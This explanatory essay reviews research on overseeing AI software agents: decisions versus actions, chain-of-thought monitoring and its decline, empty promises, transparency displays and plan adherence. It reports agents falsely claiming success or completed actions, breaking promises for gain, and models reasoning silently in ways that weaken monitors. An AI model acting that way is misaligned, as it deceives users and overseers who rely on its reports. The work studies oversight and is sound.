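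A person skimming a long piece of reasoning might make the same mistake, though Wang did not test human readers. In the archive example, suppose the user thinks archiving and deleting are equally likely, and the agent announces that it will archive. If announcements are wrong 0.7% of the time, the user's belief in archiving should rise from 0.5 to 0.993. If they are wrong 26.4% of the time, it should rise only to about 0.74, below the 0.92 the user reached on seeing the "Archive" folder appear. A clearly labelled decision is therefore better evidence than the folder, but a decision the user has to find in the reasoning may be weaker evidence.

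Software agents probably match their words to their actions less reliably than the poker figures suggest. In poker, the stated decision and the action are the same word, such as "call", a line or so apart in the same reply. A software agent has to turn "archive the old files" into a command with the right paths and options, and it can get these wrong after announcing its decision correctly. Small error rates also add up. If 0.7% of announcements didn't match the action and the errors were independent, a run with 100 announced actions would have about an even chance of at least one mismatch.

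The gap also seems to widen when agents have to do more than repeat a word, or when they have a reason to act differently from what they said. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which agents agreed to follow instructions on how to work and broke them in the same turn, or broke public promises when they stood to gain from it. Whether agents keep to plans with many steps is a separate question.

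### From the reasoning to the stated decision

To find the remaining gap, Wang had the models write four labelled lines before each action, giving the estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. Wang could then check whether each decision followed from the model's own figures and statement of the rule.

Haiku's decision often did not follow from its reasoning. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but Haiku decided to call, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". Haiku made this kind of error in 11.3% of its decisions, while its action contradicted its stated decision in 0.7%. Wang therefore attributes most of the mismatch to the step from reasoning to decision.

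Of the 653 errors by Haiku that Wang could break down, 38% came from a poor estimate of the chance of winning, 33% came from misapplying the rule, and 29% were close calls. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, and most of its errors came from poor estimates or close calls.

When Haiku misapplied the rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time. If it had simply been bad at comparing numbers, the errors should have gone in both directions. Wang then told it to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the hand. This cut the misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so at least part of the problem was a tendency toward caution that a prompt could reduce.

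These results suggest that an agent's stated decision is the better guide to what it will do next, while its reasoning is more useful for judging whether the decision is good. Suppose an agent's reasoning notes that signed contracts must stay, but it decides to archive all two hundred files. A user who reads only the decision will predict the next action correctly but miss that the contracts were supposed to stay.

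Few office tasks have a rule as exact as the one in the poker study, so it will often be harder to tell whether a decision follows from the reasoning. The models in the study are also weaker than the best ones now available, and Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner differed, so other models may not make the same errors.

### From the computation to the reasoning text

A user who reads the reasoning carefully still can't tell whether it gives the real reasons for the decision. Wang describes 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which misleading features of a question influenced models' answers but did not appear in the models' explanations.

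*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined when a model settles on its choice. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. It had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points and forced the model to choose a move immediately, to find out which one it favoured at that stage.

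In the median decision, the favoured move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a commitment to a move in the written reasoning, and in all but one of them the preference had settled before that point. The median gap was 523 tokens (word fragments), or several hundred words, during which a reader would probably have thought the choice was still open.

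The reasoning still influenced the choice after the model's preference had "settled", which meant only that the preference did not change again when nobody interfered. When the researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move only about 10% of the time.

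The agent did not always act on relevant facts it knew. In three cases the researchers describe, the model chose to move in a direction blocked by a wall, but when they asked it separately, it correctly answered that the wall was in the way. Three cases in a grid world are not much evidence about office software, but they are a reason not to assume that an agent will act on every fact it can state.

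Models have also begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended checking models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that they intend to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do this might be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

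Models can now solve harder problems without showing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the change to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. The researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

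The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a form of extra training that makes the reasoning text carry more information about what the model then produces. The training substantially restored monitorability in models deliberately made harder to monitor, and it also helped with unaltered models. The readers in those tests were automated monitors, so we don't yet know whether people would also find the text more informative.

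Most of this research is about catching misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor is typically another AI model, which reviews an agent's actions and reasoning. A user who asks an agent to clear out a folder usually just wants to know how it understood the request. An agent that reasons silently can still announce its decision in one line, and that line can be as accurate as if the agent had shown its reasoning.

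When an agent writes out less of its reasoning, the user loses a chance to catch a misreading early. For example, an agent asked to archive old files might reason that "old" probably means unopened for a year. If it doesn't write that down, the user may see only "Archiving 200 old files", which looks right even to someone who meant something else by "old". Its announcements therefore need to be more specific. "Archiving 200 files that nobody has opened since last December" shows how the agent interpreted "old", even if its reasoning is hidden.

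### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Suppose the user tells the agent to leave signed contracts alone in future, and it replies "I'll remember that next time". If the agent has no memory that lasts beyond the session, it can't keep this promise. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, a promise to do something later that neither the agent's tools nor the way it runs makes possible. They draw on the philosophy of language, particularly John Searle's point that a promise presupposes that the speaker can keep it.

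A promise can be empty for three reasons. The agent may lack the ability to keep it, as in the memory example. The agent may not be running at the right time, as when a chatbot promises a reminder for tomorrow but runs only when the user writes to it. Or the agent may promise that someone else will act, such as a colleague who will call, when it has no way to pass on the request. Someone who knows how the agent is set up can detect all three from the reply alone.

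Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four open-weight models of modest size. With no tools and no information about how they were running, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely reported having already done something in 8.7%.

That figure depends a lot on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, including almost all the requests to remember something, which produced the most failures. On requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%. The automated checker also raised some false alarms. Allowing for these, the researchers put the overall rate at 31.5% or more. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it told users when it couldn't do something. It also judged the replies,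 including its own.

Giving the models a scheduling tool lowered the failure rate to 14.8% but created a new kind of failure, in which the agent promised a reminder and never called the tool to set it. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, and with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures without tools | Change in failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
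|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 points | No clear change | +1.9 points |
| Also tell it to call the right tool or say that it can't help | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

Rewriting worked best, but it only removed the false promise. It didn't set the reminder, so the user had to arrange one some other way.

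Revealing actions don't help users detect an empty promise, because an agent that will never send a reminder looks the same as one that is waiting for the right time. Users need to see whether the agent has scheduled the reminder when it promises to send it. An interface could show the scheduler's entry ("Reminder set for 9:00") beside the agent's sentence, and show nothing if no entry exists.

### Checking the words against the actions

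Users can catch different mistakes by checking what an agent says it will do and what it actually does, which is the main reason to check both. If the agent writes that it will delete files the user wanted archived, the user can see the mistake before anything happens, even though the agent's words and actions agree. If the announcement matches what the user wanted, the user can tell whether the agent does what it announced only by checking the commands and their effects.

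Software could do part of the comparison. An agent could attach a short labelled statement to each important action, like the decision line in the poker study, giving the operation, the files and any exceptions. A separate program could compare this statement with the command. If the statement gives the operation as "move" and the command contains an option that deletes the originals, the program could warn the user before the command runs. The program would need a list of what common commands do, but not the agent's reasoning, and the user wouldn't have to read every command.

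An agent's announcement and its revealing action are not independent pieces of evidence, because they come from the same model and can share a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that a certain command copies files into the archive before removing them. It will sincerely announce that it is archiving the files and will create the "Archive" folder, but the command will remove the files without copying them.

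The agent could expose this mistake by moving five files first and showing the number of files in both folders. If the project folder has lost five files and the archive has gained five, the result matches the announcement. If the archive is still empty, the user has lost five files instead of two hundred. A single command that deletes everything at once can't be tested this way, so the user has only the announcement and the text of the command to judge by.

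## How much to display: the situation awareness-based transparency model

An agent that displays "Archiving 200 old files" could also show its progress, why it chose those files and what will happen to documents that link to them. Each addition might help the user catch a mistake, but it also gives them more to read. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory faced the same trade-off with military robots and planning software, and proposed a model that sorts what an agent could display into three levels.

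### From situation awareness to agent transparency

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will probably happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, illustrates the levels with a fighter pilot. The pilot sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what their grouping and location suggest about their objectives, and judges how likely they are to attack.

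When an agent does part of the work, the person needs the same kind of awareness of the agent. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT model, which lists what the agent should display to support each of Endsley's levels:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goal and plan.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
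- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are.

Endsley's levels build on one another, since a pilot who hasn't seen other aircraft can't predict what they will do. The SAT levels, however, are independent, so a display can include one without the others, as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) explain in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. In an emergency, for example, a user might need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, though Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

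*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also starts from Endsley's model of situation awareness but numbers the levels differently, with goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3. In the SAT model, both belong to level 1.

For the project files, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent displays | A mistake the user could catch |
|---|---|---|
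| 1 | Goal: archive old project files. Selected 200 of 640. Next: move them to "Archive". | The user wanted the files deleted |
| 2 | Counted a file as old if nobody has opened it since last December. Left out signed contracts. | By "old" the user meant files from finished projects |
| 3 | Links in six documents will break. Four colleagues will lose access to 30 shared files. Moving the files back should restore both. Did not check for links from outside this drive. | The colleagues need those files on Monday |

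Level 1 alone would not reveal the second mistake. The third mistake can happen even when the user and agent agree on everything in the first two rows. How much to display therefore depends partly on which mistakes are likely and how harmful they would be. Forecasts matter less for a private folder of duplicates than for a folder a whole team uses.

### The first experiments

The Autonomous Squad Member was a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while keeping track of the robot through its display. Each participant used four versions of the display. The first showed level 1, the second added the main reason for the robot's current action, the third added forecasts, such as its use of supplies, and the fourth added information about uncertainty. When the robot met an obstacle, the researchers paused the simulation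 and asked participants about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next.

Participants knew the robot's status equally well with every version. They understood its reasons better with the third version than with the second, and predicted its future state better with the third than with either of the first two. The effect was modest: the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. The improvement in understanding reasons is a little odd, because the second version already showed them. Perhaps the third version's forecast of dwindling supplies made it clearer why the robot would take a detour to save them. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and participants reported the same workload with every version.

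The IMPACT experiments, which take their name from a US military project on controlling several uncrewed vehicles at once, asked students to defend a base. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan over another, and its recommendation was sometimes wrong. In the first of these experiments, by Mercado and colleagues, students did better with each added level. The percentages below follow from the figures in Bhaskara's review:

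| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertain forecasts | 89% | 81% |

The display in the last row added statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". These hardly changed how often students accepted good plans, but students rejected bad ones 14 percentage points more often. The right-hand column matters more for someone supervising a software agent, because it measures how often people catch the agent's mistakes. Even with the fullest display, students accepted about one bad plan in five. Their decisions took no longer, and they reported no extra workload.

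Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) followed up in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* with a version that separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. People again performed best with everything on display, but this time they took longer to decide. According to an early report of the results, they also rated the fullest display the least usable, but the report omitted the statistics needed to judge the difference.

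### When an extra detail made people less careful

RoboLeader was an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy of three vehicles. Users' complacency, meaning accepting its recommendations without checking them, was a known problem. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing RoboLeader's reasons would reduce complacency. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw both, along with the age of the report the reason came from, such as one hour.

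In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Those who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who did not. Adding the age of the report undid most of this improvement. The age was accurate and only a few characters long, but it was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened.

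The group that saw only the reason made the fewest such mistakes, but it also gave the agent the lowest ratings for trust and usability. A company that chose among these displays by asking users which they preferred would have picked one that led to more of these mistakes. A display can help people by making them doubt a recommendation, even if they like the display less.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons now made little difference overall, and results depended more on the person. When the agent gave reasons, people who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others. Wright and colleagues concluded that giving people more information about the task itself may reduce the harm from confusing explanations. For the file task, this would mean letting the user see the folder as well as the agent's account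 of it.

### How well the evidence agrees

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, wrote that the squad robot and IMPACT experiments "consistently" showed that people performed better as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara, also in 2017, reviewed five studies, including work on RoboLeader, and judged that the results had "not been clear-cut" about how much information to show or what kind.

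The inclusion of RoboLeader explains some of the disagreement. The studies also tested different things under the name "high transparency", which meant forecasts in one study, uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third. Showing the agent's reasons usually improved people's decisions. Adding more information helped students reject bad plans in IMPACT but did harm in RoboLeader. In another study, on planning a route for soldiers and a robot, people who saw forecasts used more fuel than people who saw only reasons.

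Bhaskara also found that only one of the five studies, the one on the squad robot, had measured situation awareness. The SAT model is built on the assumption that a better display improves awareness, which in turn improves decisions. Most of the experiments measured decisions under different displays but didn't measure awareness, so they can't show whether the model explains their results.

The evidence on workload is more uniform. None of the three studies that measured it found that more transparency made people report a higher workload. But the second IMPACT experiment suggests that people can spend longer reading without feeling overworked. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The displays in these military studies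 consisted of icons, a few sentences and small charts. A software agent's trace can run to hundreds of lines, so the finding that transparency didn't raise reported workload may not carry over.

### Information in both directions

The original SAT model covers only what the agent shows the person. In 2018 Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues proposed a revised version, the Dynamic SAT model, in which the person also shares goals, reasons and expectations with the agent. Each side keeps track of who is responsible for which parts of the task.

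They give the example of an agent whose plan takes three constraints into account. The operator knows from an intelligence report the agent hasn't seen that one constraint doesn't matter, and tells the agent to ignore it. If the agent hadn't listed its constraints, the operator might never have realised that the plan could be better.

The revised model also links the levels, so a change at one affects the others. Suppose the agent's reasoning shows that it is leaving out every file that another document links to, and the user replies that broken links don't matter. The agent can now select more files, and its forecast has to include the links that will break. If the display updates only the plan, the user will see an outdated forecast.

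The experiments behind the revision tested communication from the agent to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues left the other direction to later studies. They thought a chat box would require either extensive training for the person or an agent that could understand ordinary language well. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but the user still has to notice what needs correcting.

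### What changes with language models

In the first IMPACT experiment, the agent's recommendation could be wrong, but the information supporting it was always accurate. Students could therefore use true statements about speed and fog to work out that a plan was bad. A language model generates its level 2 text, and the research on written reasoning suggests that this text may not reflect the computation behind the model's choice. The students had accurate explanations when they reached the 81% rejection rate, and inaccurate ones might help people much less or even mislead them.

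One response is to show the information the agent relied on, not only a written explanation, so that the user can check it. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched agents manage simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft each agent considered relevant. The controllers could see that one agent was too cautious, because it treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk even though the speed difference was only 12 knots. These were experts thinking aloud in early design sessions, so ordinary users might identify fewer problems. In the file example, the agent could list the selected files with their "last opened" dates, which the user could check against the folder without trusting the agent's explanation.

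Even level 1 information can be false when a language model writes it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that reports an updated reservation and a $686 refund when the database has no record of the change. The study examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs by models from eight families. In two types of task where only the agent could act on the system, false reports of success made up 44–52% of failures. In a third type, where a simulated user could check the system's state independently, they made up 3%. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the user's access may not explain the whole gap. These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't measure how often an agent's report is false overall.

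Software can supply much of level 1 without the language model. A line such as "200 files in Archive" should come from counting the files in the folder. The language model would then supply only what counting can't show, such as how it understood the goal.

Level 3 is harder to provide for software agents than for a convoy. The military displays forecast a few quantities, such as time, fuel and sensor coverage, for vehicles on a map. Moving a folder can affect links, backups, shared access and other people's work, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) observes that such wider effects make failures harder to repair. A program can calculate some of these effects, for instance by searching for documents that link to the files. A language model can suggest others but may miss some, and a user could take an empty list to mean there will be no side effects. The example display therefore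 includes a line on what the agent did not check.

Researchers are only beginning to test these levels directly with language-model agents. Ravi (2026) lists a study of how well users understand and verify agents under different transparency conditions. The paper was then under review for OzCHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference. Until its results are available, the best evidence on what people want from such displays comes from interviews.

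### Different readers of the same trace

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology company. All had built at least a prototype of a system in which several language-model agents work together, and they used their systems in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five included designers and product managers.

Their answers depended on whom they had in mind. For developers, they wanted detailed records of what each agent was doing and what it knew when it made a decision, because errors might enter there. For users, they favoured summaries, clear limits on what the system can do, and proof that it works. People concerned with regulation wanted to trace how the system had used data and arrived at an answer. Naik and colleagues point out that these needs can conflict, because details that help a developer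 can overwhelm a user, and a user's summary may omit what an auditor needs.

The SAT model assumes a single operator, so it has no rule for whose version of level 2 to show. For the project files, a developer might need the exact search command and its output, while the user needs to know what "old" means. An auditor might ask whether the agent opened any confidential files. One complete record could serve all three if the interface gave each a different view. With several agents, the interface would also have to show which agent passed the file list to which. One participant suggested showing these exchanges as a group chat when the agents converse and as a flow diagram when they follow a fixed process.

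The "catch-22" in the paper's title concerns timing. One participant thought transparency was crucial for long-term trust, but said potential adopters first need to see that the system works at all. Another observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the agent may not have recorded the information they need.

The interviews can't show which display works best. All the participants came from one company, and the researchers learned about ordinary users' needs from people who build the systems. Some participants thought it was too early to design transparency for users at all, but ordinary users might disagree.

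### The price of detail

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, put the choice between understanding and workload into mathematical form. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for a summary that keeps what the reader needs and drops the rest. It chooses the summary Z with the highest value of

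I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, Y is what the reader wants to predict, and Z is the summary. I(Y;Z) measures how much the summary reveals about Y, and I(X;Z) measures how much of the full detail the summary contains. Both are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The number β sets how much each bit of detail counts against the summary, so a higher β suits a busier reader.

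Suppose a folder contains 256 files and the agent will move the half that nobody has opened since December. The user wants to know whether any given file will move. The agent could show every file separately, divide the files by when someone last opened them, or divide them into four equally common file types. If each type has as many old files as new ones, the scores with β at 0.1 are:

| Summary | Detail, I(X;Z) | What it reveals about which files will move, I(Y;Z) | Score |
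|---|---|---|---|
| Every file separately | 8 bits | 1 bit | 0.2 |
| Opened since December or not | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| Four file types | 2 bits | 0 bits | −0.2 |

The user can learn everything they wanted to know from the division by date, with an eighth of the detail. The division by type is more detailed but reveals nothing useful. An agent's trace can also be detailed but unhelpful if it reports every click and omits the rule for choosing files.

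Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience by giving participants summaries of the values of squares on a grid or of a set of colours. The summaries were heat maps that merged the squares or colours into one to eight regions. The researchers based some on the true values and others on something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position, to vary usefulness and detail separately. They measured usefulness by distortion, the error someone would make in predicting the true values from the summary. Participants ranked what mattered most, chose the best path through a grid and rated their workload. Each of the two experiments had 45 participants after exclusions.

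More distortion went with worse rankings in every task (correlations from −0.40 to −0.97). The link between detail and workload was weaker. It was clear for a grid with random values (0.53), but in each of the other three tasks it was small enough to be chance. When the researchers combined the tasks within each experiment and allowed for differences between people, workload did rise with detail in both experiments. A badly chosen summary therefore seems a more certain problem than a slightly long one, at least for displays this small.

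Distortion affected which paths people chose on the grids but had no clear effect in the colour tasks. One possible reason is that the colour summaries appeared apart from the grid where people had to act, so people had to translate from one to the other. For a file agent, this is a reason to mark the selected files in the folder view instead of describing them in a side panel.

Using the formula requires knowing Y, what the user wants to predict. This is hard to know in advance for a software agent. If the user cares about signed contracts, the division by date is no longer enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, recommends adapting the display to the field, the task and the user, which amounts to making a better guess at Y.

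Another option is to let users choose what to see. Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018), in *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, compared a display that let people request information about particular parts of an agent's reasoning with one that made them review the information in a fixed order. They found the on-demand approach promising. Its weakness for software agents is that people request details only when they have a question. A user who thinks "old" can mean only one thing has no reason to open a panel headed "How I chose these files". The agent should therefore show its interpretation of the request and any serious side effects from the start, but it can leave the commands and the full list of files for users to open if they want them.

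## Showing the plan before work starts

An agent's explanation of what it means by "old" is most useful while the project files are still in place. A plan preview is a list of intended steps that an agent shows the user before it starts work, usually in a form the user can edit. For "clear out the old project files", it might contain two steps:

1. Search the project folder for files that nobody has opened since last December.
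2. Create a folder called "Archive" and move those files into it.

A user who wanted the files deleted, or who meant files from finished projects, can now correct the agent by changing a few words. This works only if the user notices the mistake and the agent follows the approved plan, and experiments give reasons to doubt both.

### From the request to an approved plan

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that plans its work together with the user, which they call co-planning. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, drafts the plan and hands the steps to other agents that use the browser, write code or read files. With the file request, a session would go roughly like this:

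1. The user types the request. If the Orchestrator finds it unclear, it asks a question before planning.
2. The Orchestrator drafts the steps. Each has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
3. The user rewrites a step or types a comment, such as "leave signed contracts where they are". The Orchestrator shows an updated plan, which the user can change again.
4. The user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". Execution doesn't start before this.
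5. The Orchestrator works through the plan. On each round it checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change, while a progress bar counts the finished steps.
6. If something unexpected happens, such as the archive drive running out of space, the Orchestrator drafts a new plan and asks the user to approve it.

The steps are in ordinary language so that people can read and edit them. A plan written as a Python program would allow more complicated procedures, but fewer users could check it. Mozannar and colleagues see reasons to involve the user even when a request is clear. Someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. If the plan starts with a search on Amazon, the user can change the shop.

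In that design, the user approves the whole plan at the start. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for scientists in which planning and execution alternate. The user highlights a question in a working document, and the agent offers several plans to choose from. The user can edit the chosen plan like any bulleted list and assign each step to the agent or to themselves. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the program replaces them. The user can then run the whole plan, or stop after each step to correct the result (for instance, by removing irrelevant papers from a search) and change the remaining steps accordingly.

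Offering several plans might also help with ambiguous requests, although Feng and colleagues did not test this. If one plan would archive the project files and another would delete them, a user who had thought of only one reading of the request would see the other.

Some coding agents have a planning mode, in which the developer and the agent settle on an approach before the agent writes the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise such agents. One said that when the agent kept missing the point in planning mode, they wrote the crucial piece of code themselves and gave it to the agent. Another questioned the agent about its proposals, asking, for example, why the program needed two classes.

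### What people did with the plans

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa in a lab study, and their plans contained 86 completed steps. They edited about a third of the steps, reassigned 17% between themselves and the agent, and added 12 of their own, but left most of the agent's steps unchanged. They found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window running the same agent (a median rating of 4 against 3 out of 5) and about as easy to use. Ratings of usefulness didn't clearly differ. The chat version had neither an editable plan nor editable results, so the study can't show which of these features made Cocoa easier to steer.

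In a study of Magentic-UI, 12 people used it to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. Many edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan from scratch. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it did not adopt their changes. Several complained of wordy plans with more than one idea in a step. One newcomer said they judged the plans leniently because they did not know exactly how the system worked.

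Mozannar and colleagues also tested the agent with a simulated user, a language model that was given a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent's success rate on 162 questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so planning together accounts for only some of the gain.

### Why editing plans did not improve trust

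A larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), tested user involvement in planning separately from supervision during the run. It randomly assigned 248 people to four groups. The groups differed in whether participants could edit the agent's plan or only read it, and in whether they could check and correct each action or the agent ran on its own. Everyone worked through the same six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's original plans were perfect for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

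Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. They expected editing to help, because looking for things to fix should put people in a critical frame of mind. The table compares the two groups whose agent ran on its own:

| Task | Quality of original plan (1–5) | Trust well placed, reading only | Trust well placed, editing | Correct result, reading only | Correct result, editing |
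|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11% | 13% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 21% | 20% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 10% | 10% | 44% | 36% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 80% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 85% | 6% | 3% |

Trust was well placed about 50% of the time in all four groups. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have scored exactly 50%, and the table suggests that most people came close to doing that. Editing had a statistically clear effect on trust only in the alarm task, where it made trust less accurate.

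The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting a step in two, yet only 10% of those in the table who could edit the plan ended up with the correct result. The plan correctly described what the user wanted, but a person reading it could easily miss the flaw in how the agent would turn a step into an action.

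He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to the polish of the plans, which all had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Another possible reason is that editing a plan didn't show people what the agent would do with it. They found out only when execution began, and by then they could no longer change the plan.

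Editing also did some harm. The average quality of the three perfect plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, as people removed or altered details the agent needed. Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They also felt less confident about the plans, but this didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones.

The trust score has a weakness, because it compares trust with the quality of the plan rather than the result. People who trusted the credit card plan were counted as wrong, although the agent paid the bill correctly 78% of the time. Trust in the Japan plan was counted as right, although the result was usually wrong because the agent picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action in the Japan task got a correct result in 22–23% of cases, which was a clear improvement, but most of them still missed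 the problem.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. The result about people may last longer, because a stronger model will write fewer flawed plans, but there is no obvious reason its flawed plans would look less tidy.

### Whether the agent follows the plan

Even when the final plan was perfect, the agent in that experiment failed in 235 of 717 cases, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. Other agents skip steps or do them in a different order.

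*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three open-weight models each wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop. The plan stayed in the model's prompt, but the program did not make the model follow it.

A second program then compared the plan with what the agent had done. It dropped any text in the plan that didn't describe an action and matched each remaining step to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step appeared in the declared order, though the agent could do other things in between. For example, a file agent that planned to check for signed contracts and then move the files could open other folders along the way, but it would fail if it moved the files before checking.

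| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

On Mind2Web, Qwen followed longer plans less often: 62% of the shortest plans, 32% of those with four or five steps, 18% of those with six or seven, and 4% of those with more than ten. Some of this drop occurs because a longer plan gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent had an 85% chance of getting each step right, it would follow 61% of three-step plans but only 17% of eleven-step plans. The measured drop is steeper, so the agent may also be more likely to miss any given step in a long plan.

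The exact percentages are uncertain. When two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. People evidently differ on what counts as carrying out a step. The rule is also strict, since a run that misses one step out of ten fails just like a run that ignores the plan.

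None of the three models is closed or among the strongest now available, so the study's rates can't be applied to the best commercial agents. Users also didn't edit or approve the plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in 21,120 runs of a coding agent, including one closed model, the fairly small GPT-5 mini. The standard plan, taken from the agent's built-in instructions, was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and then check the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped writing the test. Closed models can therefore depart from a plan too, but this result doesn't show how often the strongest ones do.

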